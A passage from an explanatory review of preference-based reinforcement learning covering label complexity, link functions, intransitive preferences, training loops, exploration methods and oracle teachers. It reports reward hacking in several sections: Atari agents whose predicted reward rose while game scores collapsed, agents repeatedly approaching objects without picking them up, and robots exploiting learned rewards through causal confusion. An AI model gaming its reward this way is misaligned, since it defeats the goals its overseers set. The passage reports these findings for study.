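3. If not, it works out how much better than the reference the behaviour is according to each remaining candidate. If the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, it returns one of their answers and leaves the teacher alone.
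4. If they disagree, the teacher compares the behaviour with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and returns that.
5. It then discards the candidates that fit the measured differences too poorly.

Suppose the designer of a walking robot knows that the reward consists of points for distance and a penalty for falling, but doesn't know the size of either. After the teacher has judged a few runs with different distances and some falls, the reward functions that fit those judgments imply the same judgment in almost every other case. The robot may need thousands more episodes to learn to walk, but the interface can score most of them without asking the teacher.

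Theorem 4 in the paper makes this precise. Suppose an algorithm that sees rewards needs $C$ episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, and still succeeds when each reward is off by up to $g$. Combined with the interface, it needs the same $C$ episodes, plus a number of labels on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible differences. The number $d$, called the eluder dimension, measures the complexity of the set of candidate reward functions. Roughly, it is the largest number of times that new behaviour can still surprise a learner whose reward function fits everything so far. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $d$ is roughly the number of features.

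The number of labels therefore depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how accurate the estimate must be, not directly on the number of episodes. This is an advantage over asking the teacher about every episode. Wang and colleagues also compare the interface with learning the whole reward function before training. Without a good initial dataset, that would require exploring the environment thoroughly in advance, which is at least as hard as the original problem. With the interface, the learning algorithm explores and the teacher only judges what it finds.

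"No extra interaction" doesn't mean few labels, however. For a small environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where the teacher compares single steps, the bounds are on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2} \text{ episodes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2 S^2 A^2}{\alpha^2 \epsilon^2} \text{ labels}$$

Doubling the number of states doubles the bound on episodes but quadruples the bound on labels. Wang and colleagues also describe a more specialised algorithm that is less sensitive to the complexity of the reward, but its label count depends on how hard the environment's dynamics are to learn.

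The interface also requires independent answers each time the same question is asked. A program can provide them by adding fresh noise, but a person who has just chosen A over B will probably choose A again, so repeated answers add little information. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about one of their own extensions, in which the teacher ranks several copies of the same two items at once.

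### The link function has to be known

Theorem 4 assumes a known link function, but nobody knows a human teacher's exact link function. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and records one batch of episodes with the old policy and another with the new one. The teacher says which batch has the higher average return. After several comparisons, the algorithm moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new policy won the majority, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

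Comparing averages over many attempts avoids the problem with the gamble, because those averages are close to the expected return, which the agent has to maximise. Suppose the safe option is worth 0.4 and the teacher makes no errors. If the teacher compares one attempt at each option, the gamble wins half the time, so the learner can't tell which option is better. If the teacher compares the averages of 100 attempts, the gamble wins about 97% of the time. A noisier teacher chooses the gamble less often but still more than half the time, so with enough comparisons the learner can rely on the majority without knowing the link function. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average large batches accurately.

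Their guarantee is also weaker than that of Wang and colleagues. The algorithm approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve much, but a very different policy might still be better.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with a program as the teacher. In one condition the program followed the logistic link that the competing methods assume. In the other, its probability of choosing rose in a straight line with the difference in return. The final returns were as follows:

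| Method | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Similar search, assumes logistic link | 3,079 | 2,831 | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| Reward model, assumes logistic link | 195 | 195 | 9 | −37 |

The wrong assumption reduced the similar search method's return by 8% on Hopper and 22% on HalfCheetah, and Sign-SZPO's by about 2 to 3%. The reward model did badly under both links, so its result doesn't show how much a wrong link lowers return. Zhang and Ying report that the policy learned to score well on the reward model while getting worse at the task. Every method received only one pair of episodes between updates, which is little data for training a reward model. All methods also started from a policy that copied an expert, so the experiment measures how well labels improve existing behaviour.

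A teacher's departures from the assumed model also weaken theoretical guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses a setting where several imperfect teachers label the same behaviour. Their accumulated departures add a separate term to the bound on the agent's losses. Extra teachers don't help the agent learn how the environment works, because they all judge the same episodes.

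### The slope must not vanish

The $\alpha^2$ in the denominator of Theorem 4's bound can make the bound too large to be useful. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens quickly on both sides. $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if returns can differ by at most 1, about 23,000 if they can differ by up to 5, and about 490 million if they can differ by up to 10. Wang and colleagues list this exponential growth as an open problem and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could reduce it.

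When one clip is far better than another, the teacher almost always chooses it, and the label would have been the same if the clip had been somewhat worse. The interface seems especially prone to this problem because it compares everything with a run of a random policy. Once the agent is competent, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer distinguish good from excellent behaviour.

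Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential growth by updating the opponent. Their algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent, then makes the improved policy the new opponent. Each round needs only a modest improvement, so the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. The number of rounds is about equal to the reward range $R$, and the bound on the total number of labels grows as $R^7$. Doubling the range multiplies this bound by 128, which is still steep, but far less so than exponential growth when the range is large.

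The proof covers one-step problems, in which a language model receives a prompt and gives one answer. Chen and colleagues leave multi-step problems for future work. Their experiments, in which another model supplied the labels, are consistent with the explanation. When they trained a language model by comparing its answers with those of the initial model, the distribution of its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. The distribution changed more when both answers came from the current model, although the two methods had similar final win rates against the initial model (91% and 89%).

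More recently, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves that in one-step problems, learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from rewards directly, despite the loss of information. The proof uses a new measure of complexity designed for comparisons, because the usual eluder dimension grows when the link function is nearly flat. The result may not hold for a robot that acts over thousands of steps, since the differences between returns can grow with the length of the episode.

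### The true reward has to be among the candidates

The remaining premise of Theorem 4 is that the true reward is one of the candidate reward functions. If it isn't, the interface can return wrong scores without any warning. Suppose all candidates for the walking robot depend only on distance and falls, but the teacher also cares about a natural gait. The candidates may come to agree on the score for a fast, ugly run. The interface then returns that score without querying the teacher, who would have objected.

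A large neural network makes this less likely because it can represent many more reward functions, but its inputs still limit it. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues receives the screen image and not the agent's action, so it couldn't represent a penalty for an action unless the action's effect was visible. A broader set of candidates also has a larger $d$ and needs more labels, so the designer has to weigh the extra labels against the risk of excluding the true reward.

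### Preferences that no reward function fits

Sometimes there is no true reward to include. A reward function puts all behaviour on a single scale, so if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C, then A must beat C. Wang and colleagues cite experiments published by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, which found that people's preferences can violate this rule.

Suppose teachers compare three gaits for the walking robot. They prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels on each pair still produces a reward function without an error. It gives A and B the same score, because both win 55% of their comparisons overall, and puts C below them. A robot that maximises this reward may settle on gait A, although the teachers prefer C to A.

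Wang and colleagues use a different definition of the best policy for such cases, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, possibly a random mixture of behaviours, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. In the example, it uses gait A half the time, gait B a sixth of the time and gait C a third of the time. Against gait A, for instance, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

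of its comparisons, and the result against B and C is the same. Such a mixture always exists, however tangled the preferences are.

An agent can find it by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues run two learners in separate copies of the environment. If the teacher's preferences depend only on how each episode ends, as they might for a kitchen-cleaning robot, the teacher compares the two final states. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Because each learner's opponent keeps changing, its rewards change from episode to episode, so it uses an algorithm that can handle such changes. In a small environment, this method takes on the order of $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, with one label for each pair. If the preferences depend on the whole episode, the learner needs a more elaborate algorithm.

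Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Human-in-the-loop*, 2022) also avoid assuming a reward function. They directly estimate the probability that one episode beats another, and measure how far the agent's policies fall short of a 50% win rate against the best policy. The total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows with the square root of $K$, so the average shortfall halves when the number of episodes quadruples. They prove that no algorithm can do much better when the preferences and the environment have a simple linear form.

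A policy can win most comparisons and still earn a low return. Suppose a new gait takes the robot slightly further than the old one in 60% of episodes and destroys its leg in the other 40%. An error-free teacher who sees one episode of each prefers the new gait 60% of the time, so the new gait is the von Neumann winner, but it is much worse under any sensible reward function. Wang and colleagues note that the two definitions agree when a reward function explains the preferences and the environment is deterministic. In other cases, learning without a reward function also means ignoring how large a loss is.

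Preferences may also fail to fit a single reward because the teacher cares about several things at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth label, "incomparable", to the usual two preferences and the tie. A tie means two clips are equally good in every respect. If one car drives faster and the other more safely, the clips are incomparable because each is better in one respect. Recording them as a tie would train a reward model to give both the same score. Discarding the comparison, as Ibarz and colleagues do, loses the information that the teacher's goals conflict.

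Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model so that it learns one reward for each goal, given the number of goals in advance. They prove that with two or more goals, no model that handles the four labels sensibly can have a loss that is convex in the differences between the clips' values, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best fit. The result is also a set of policies instead of a single best one, and no other policy beats any of them on every goal. Someone still has to decide how much safety to give up for speed, because the labels don't determine this.

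## How behaviour is learned from labels

Once a reward model fits the labels, the agent still has to find behaviour that scores well on it. The teacher compares clips of the agent's own attempts, so the policy affects which clips the teacher sees. The teacher's labels then shape the reward model, which in turn changes the policy.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

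1. The policy acts in the environment, and the current reward model scores each step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
2. A program cuts short clips out of the recorded behaviour, chooses pairs of them and sends the pairs to the teacher.
3. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far and passes its updated parameters back to the first process.

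The reward model needs some labels before it can guide learning, so the teacher starts by comparing clips of an untrained policy. These comparisons provide a quarter of all labels in the robot tasks and the first 500 in the Atari games. In the games, the reward model also trains on these labels before the policy starts to learn, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model may pick up bad behaviour that it can't later unlearn.

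After that, the reward model scores nearly all of the agent's behaviour. In the longest runs by Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 labels, each comparing two 25-step clips, covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%.

The learning algorithm uses the predicted reward as it would any other reward, but the predicted reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked well with changing rewards in earlier studies. Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and reuses stored experience. Each time their algorithm reuses a stored step, it recomputes the step's reward with the current reward model.

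Deep Q-learning and the policy-gradient method both learned from labels, but their relative scores varied greatly by game. Without demonstrations, deep Q-learning scored about 1,600 in Enduro with 6,800 labels, while the policy-gradient method scored 0 with 5,500. In BeamRider, the policy-gradient method scored about 10,000 and deep Q-learning about 3,000. A low score may therefore be due more to the learning algorithm than to the labels.

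### Choosing clips for the teacher

Christiano and colleagues build their reward model from three networks. They train each network on its own sample of the labels, drawn at random with replacement, so a label may appear twice in one sample and not at all in another. Because the labels don't determine the scale of the rewards, the researchers rescale each network's rewards to the same spread before averaging them, so that no network outweighs the others.

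The three networks also help choose which pairs of clips the teacher compares. The program draws ten candidate pairs for every pair it sends to the teacher. Each network predicts which clip the teacher will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the networks put the chance that the teacher prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5 each for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the predictions differ only for the first. A label for the second pair would probably add little, because all three networks predict that the teacher is equally likely to prefer either clip.

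Choosing the pairs on which the networks disagree most doesn't reliably help. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, using 700 oracle labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. On some tasks, the agent did better when the program picked pairs at random. They call their method a crude approximation and suggest that a better one would estimate how useful each answer is likely to be. Networks can disagree, for instance, about odd clips that the policy will never produce again, and labels on those clips are wasted. Ibarz and colleagues also found disagreement no better than random choice in their games. Since the extra networks slowed training, they went back to a single network and random pairs.

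In the robot tasks, the agent did much worse with the same number of labels when the teacher compared single steps instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People need some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their viewing time grows in proportion to the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the length at which this proportional growth begins.

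The remaining choice is when to ask for labels. Early labels help because an accurate reward model is useful from the start, but later labels are also needed because the agent reaches situations that no early clip shows. The rate of labelling therefore falls during training but does not stop. In the games, it is roughly proportional to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions, so it falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps. On this schedule, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues received nearly half of their 6,300 later labels in the first fifth of training.

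### Why labels have to keep coming

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the agents did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player often misses the ball but hardly ever gets it past the opponent, so its clips show many lost points and few won ones. The early labels were correct but covered only part of the game. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, and an agent that never misses then has little more reward to gain.

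In a more demanding test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine games, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though it had the advantage of a fully trained reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

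Ibarz and colleagues trace reward hacking partly to the timing of the learned reward. The learned reward generally matched the game score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. A label applies to a whole clip, so the reward model may place the reward a few steps too early, for example when the agent approaches an object instead of when it picks the object up. The agent could then approach the object repeatedly without ever picking it up.

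Such a loophole tends to close if the teacher regularly labels new clips. Once the agent exploits it often, the teacher sees clips of the behaviour and prefers others, and training on these labels lowers the reward the model predicts for it. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, they sometimes saw the score drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors.

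### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A frozen reward model can fail even if it predicts labels very well. It may be accurate only on clips like those the teacher has compared, and the policy can produce different ones. Training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highest, so if the model overrates some unusual behaviour, the agent is likely to learn it.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks, using far more labels than a person could supply. In the first task, Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In the second, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

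For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They recorded 324 episodes of this mixed quality and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs according to the true reward. Then they fitted a reward model, tested it on 1,770 pairs of new episodes and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs:

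| Task | New labels predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the failing policies than for the successful ones, so the learning algorithm didn't cause the failures. In Reacher, for example, the failing policy received a learned reward of 45.0 and the successful one received 3.4.

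The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and spinning let the arm move far faster than in the recordings. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. Tien and colleagues call such errors causal confusion because the model learns to reward something that merely accompanies success.

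They then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results in Reacher. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model needs the misleading input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same restricted observations succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

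Itch scratching was the hardest task. The robot failed even with more labels, a larger reward model, error-free preferences and no irrelevant inputs. It improved drastically only when the experimenters added an input that showed directly whether a scratch had occurred. The original inputs contained the necessary information about position and force, but the network had not learned to combine it.

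Larger and more accurate reward models did not always lead to better behaviour. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured how far two reward models were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger model was slightly closer on the recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the behaviour its policy went on to produce (0.71 against 0.60). In another experiment, reward models that predicted 99.5% of held-out labels led to worse behaviour than models that predicted 98.5%. This is a problem for anyone who has no true reward and tunes a system on held-out labels instead.

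HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, is an exception to this failure. The learned reward there was badly wrong with 780 labels but roughly right with 7,140 or more.

Fresh labels solved the problem in the Atari games, but they did not solve it here. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues recorded ten episodes of the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the old recordings, and continued to train both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted the labels accurately, but the policy still performed poorly. Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour made the problem worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

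These results conflict with those of Ibarz and colleagues. The two setups differ in their tasks, the inputs to the reward model and how much of the data was collected before training, and no experiment shows which difference explains the conflict. The teacher can use fresh labels to correct a bad reward model, but the correction may not be enough.

### When there is nothing to prefer

The loop also depends on the agent producing behaviour worth preferring. Suppose one in 1,000 clips from an untrained agent contains a reward. The first 500 comparisons show 1,000 clips, so there is a 37% chance that none contains a reward. In that case, an oracle would label every pair a tie, and the reward model would learn only to score all of this behaviour equally.

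Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where rewards are rare, even with 6,800 labels. In Hero, extra labels made no difference. Demonstrations can help an agent progress where preferences alone do not, but researchers have also looked for methods that don't need an expert.

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, first has the agent practise without a teacher. During this phase, the agent gets more reward the further its current state is from the most similar states it has already visited. For example, a robot arm that has spent its time near the table gets more reward by reaching upwards. As a result, the first clips the teacher sees are more varied than those of a random policy.

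PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Its learning algorithm stores past steps with their rewards and learns from them many times. These rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update. A few new labels can therefore change what the agent learns from all its stored experience.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add an incentive to explore after the first phase. Their method, RUNE, also trains three reward networks, but it uses their disagreement to guide the agent's actions:

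$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \, r_{\text{std}}$$

Here $r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the three predicted rewards, $r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the networks predict 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for one action and 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 for another, both average 0.2, but the second earns a bonus of about 0.015 at the start of training. The bonus draws the agent towards behaviour whose reward the networks still disagree about, and the teacher can then label clips of it.

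Liang and colleagues tested RUNE with an oracle on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the final success rates for some of the tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
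| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

RUNE was at least as good in every comparison, but some of the gains may be due to a single run. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four complete successes and one complete failure would produce that spread. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

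A more recent method, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent plan. It trains networks to predict what each action will lead to, so the agent can simulate many sequences of actions before it moves. The agent scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about that reward, the effects of the actions and the reward it could collect afterwards. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. Once the labels run out, it stops planning and follows a policy it learned along the way.

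On ten Meta-World tasks, with label budgets similar to those in earlier papers, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. These figures are averaged over one million training steps, so they reflect both learning speed and final performance. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward, so the figures can't be converted into a normalised return.

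Planning on its own brought little benefit. A version that planned without any uncertainty bonus and chose its questions in the ordinary way reached 62.6%. Nabail and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| Without bonus for uncertain later gains | 74.3% |
| Without bonus for uncertain effects of actions | 69.8% |
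| Without the new choice of clips | 69.3% |

The bonus for uncertain reward, the only bonus RUNE uses, contributed least when the other bonuses were present. Many individual results varied widely between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The last row concerns how UBP2 selects pairs of clips for the teacher to compare. It favours pairs that have high predicted reward and on which the reward networks disagree. The teacher therefore spends less time on clips that are uncertain but clearly bad. Comparing such clips may be part of what went wrong when Christiano and colleagues selected pairs by disagreement alone.

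### Learning a policy without a reward model

One way to prevent an agent from exploiting a reward model is to do without the model and fit the policy directly to the labels, as in Contrastive Preference Learning (Hejna et al., 2024).

The method assumes that teachers judge a clip by how good its actions were and not by how much reward it contains. The measure is the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the value of the state itself. It also assumes that the best policy should keep some variety in its actions. With $\alpha$ setting how much variety is worth, the policy that maximises reward plus variety is

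$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The best policy's own probabilities therefore contain the advantages, and nobody has to estimate them separately. In the Bradley-Terry model, the advantages now take the place of the rewards. Leaving out discounting, the chance that the teacher prefers clip A to clip B becomes

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{A} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \, - \, \sum_{B} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)}}$$

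Only the policy $\pi$ is unknown, so training can adjust it until these probabilities fit the labels. Suppose each clip has two steps and $\alpha$ is 1. The policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.20. It gives those in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, whose product is 0.10. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 67%. If the teacher chooses A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's.

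This turns the problem into ordinary prediction, with no reward model and no trial and error. But the labels constrain only the actions that appear in clips. If the policy halved all four probabilities in the example, the prediction would stay at 67%, and the freed probability could go to actions no teacher has judged.

Inverse Preference Learning, from 2023, removes the separate reward model but keeps reinforcement learning. It learns the long-run value of each action, calculates the rewards that would produce those values, and fits these implied rewards to the labels. Direct preference-based policy optimisation, also from 2023, trains the policy to choose actions closer to those in preferred clips and relies on many unlabelled recordings.

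Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, compared these methods with their own on ten Meta-World tasks. All of them learned from a fixed set of recordings made by four policies of different quality. The table shows average success rates with 50 and 500 labels:

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all recordings, ignoring the labels | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Direct preference-based policy optimisation | 12.7% | 13.7% |
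| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer (learned reward) | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 labels, all three direct methods did worse than copying every recording, good and bad. With 500, two of them did better than copying but worse than the method with a learned reward. Direct preference-based policy optimisation was tested without the unlabelled recordings its designers intended it to use, so its result is weak evidence of how well it works as designed.

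PAWS keeps a learned scoring network but uses only its totals for whole clips. The scores for individual steps are unreliable because labels don't show which steps earned a clip's total. The network can split a total of 10 into 2 for each of five steps or give it all to one. Most methods train the policy on these step scores. PAWS instead trains the policy to copy the recorded clips, weighting each clip by $e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the network's estimate of the clip's total advantage.

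The constant $\lambda$ controls how selective the copying is. For four clips with totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the best clip 64% of the weight, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives it 87%. Taranovic and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to reach a set effective number of clips, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, the effective number is 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 1.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. On the Meta-World tasks, they set the effective number to 10% of the available clips.

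To test their explanation, they trained policies with the same scoring network but weighted each step by its own score. With 500 labels, success fell from 78% to 67%, or to 63% with a different type of network. But the advantage of whole-clip weights probably depends on the data. Each recording came from a single policy, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to clips that mix good and bad actions, because it gives both the same weight.

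The labels may also have favoured PAWS. They came from a program that chose the clip whose actions were more probable under the best of the four policies. This rule matches the assumption, made in both PAWS and Contrastive Preference Learning, that teachers judge by advantage.

The experiment doesn't include an agent that learned from the same recordings with the true reward. The nearest substitute is the best of the four policies that made the recordings, which had trained on the true reward by trial and error. It succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 78% for PAWS with 500 labels. On four walking and running tasks, PAWS with 500 labels reached the following returns:

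| Task | PAWS | Best recorded policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 882 | 935 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d | 1,023 | 1,093 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 637 | 788 | 0.81 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,450 | 2,499 | 0.58 |

The ratios are probably somewhat too high, because Taranovic and colleagues report each method's peak during training, and finding that peak requires the true reward. But the best recorded policies had practised for hundreds of thousands of steps, while PAWS learned entirely from recordings, three quarters of which came from weaker policies.

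## The oracle: a teacher that can see the true reward

In most experiments on preference learning, a program gives the labels. Researchers call such a program an oracle. It adds up the true reward $r$ in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} (1,\,0) & \text{if } \sum_A r > \sum_B r \\ (0,\,1) & \text{if } \sum_A r < \sum_B r \\ (0.5,\,0.5) & \text{if the totals are equal} \end{cases}$$

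The oracle has no expertise in tasks such as walking, and it ignores whatever happens after a clip ends. If one robot covers 1.2 metres but is about to topple when its clip ends, and another covers 1.1 metres at a steady pace, the oracle picks the first.

Researchers use oracles mainly because people are slow. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. Ibarz and colleagues ran each of their set-ups three times in each of nine games, with up to 6,800 labels per run. A single set-up therefore used up to 183,600 labels, which would take a person about 245 hours at the 750 labels an hour they assume. An oracle answers instantly and for free. It also requires a true reward, which the experimenter can use to measure how well the agent did.

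### The 2017 results

On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 700 oracle labels did nearly as well, averaged over five runs, as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the learned reward was less stable, however. With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from, because the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

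The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The table shows the scores Ibarz and colleagues later listed for these agents. Their list omits Space Invaders.

| Game | Compared with training on the true reward | Score, 3,300 labels | Score, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Matched or came close | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pong | Matched or came close | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | Came close, but learned more slowly | 5,000 | 13,000 |
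| Seaquest | Came close, but learned more slowly | 800 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | Never matched | 20 | 20 |
| Space Invaders | Never matched | – | – |
| Enduro | Both had great difficulty | 0 | 0 |

(One sentence of the 2017 paper gives the label counts of the robot tasks for the games as well, apparently by mistake.)

In Enduro, the player earns points by overtaking other cars, which an agent driving randomly rarely does. The oracle then has almost no basis for preferring one behavior over another, and the true reward gives the learning algorithm little more to learn from. In Q\*bert, the score more than doubled between 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so a shortfall may disappear with more labels.

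### Was the agent given the reward after all?

These experiments invite an obvious objection:

1. The oracle computes its labels from the true reward.
2. The agent learns its task from those labels.
3. Therefore the agent was given the true reward, and the experiment doesn't show that it can learn without one.

Nobody disputes that the oracle's labels come from the true reward, or that the agent learns from them. Ibarz and colleagues themselves write that an oracle makes the true reward "indirectly available" to the agent. Whether the agent has therefore been given the reward depends on what "given" means.

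Learning from the oracle's labels is not the same as receiving a reward signal. An agent that trains on the true reward for 50 million steps receives 50 million numbers. The 6,800 labels in the longest runs of Ibarz and colleagues covered less than 1% of that many steps and gave no rewards for individual steps. A label with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, so all 6,800 carry at most about 11,000 bits, which is less than a page of plain text.

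Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would let the ordinary agent see its reward on only 1% of its steps. They expected such an agent to perform very poorly but did not report results.

However, a reward function can be very short, so the count doesn't settle the question. The rewards in the robot tasks are simple formulas of distances, positions and velocities. Ten weights, each stored to three digits, take about 100 bits, and 700 labels can carry up to 1,100 bits. In principle, the labels could therefore determine the entire reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant.

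Labels are meant to convey a goal. A person who gave the same 700 answers as the oracle would have produced the same reward model and policy, because a label contains no information about who gave it. An oracle experiment can therefore show that a certain number of labels of a certain quality is enough to learn a task, but not that anyone could supply such labels for a task without a reward function.

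Christiano and colleagues also tested a variant in which the oracle reported each clip's total true reward instead of a preference, and the reward model learned to predict these totals. Totals reveal more about the reward than preferences do, so if the agents succeeded because the labels leaked the reward, this variant should have done better. On the robot tasks it did much worse than comparisons. They think this is because rewards vary greatly in size, which makes totals hard to predict. In the games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

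### Why dense rewards flatter the method

One part of the objection survives the count. It concerns the work that went into the reward function before the experiment began.

Suppose two clips show an untrained walker falling over, once after 31 centimetres and once after 30. If the true reward is the distance covered, the oracle prefers the first clip, and the reward model learns that forward movement is good. If the true reward is 1 for reaching a finish line and 0 otherwise, the oracle reports a tie. The designer who chose distance as the reward already knew that moving forward counts as progress, and the oracle's labels pass this knowledge on. In a task that has no reward function, nobody has yet worked out what counts as progress.

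The effect on the labels can be large. The table assumes that a certain share of clips contain a reward and that all such clips have the same total. The first row shows a dense reward, where no two clips have the same total.

| Clips that contain a reward | Ties | Information per label | Information in 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with different totals | 0% | 1.00 bit | 6,800 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 0.86 bits | 5,850 bits |
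| 1 in 100 | 98% | 0.16 bits | 1,090 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.02 bits | 155 bits |

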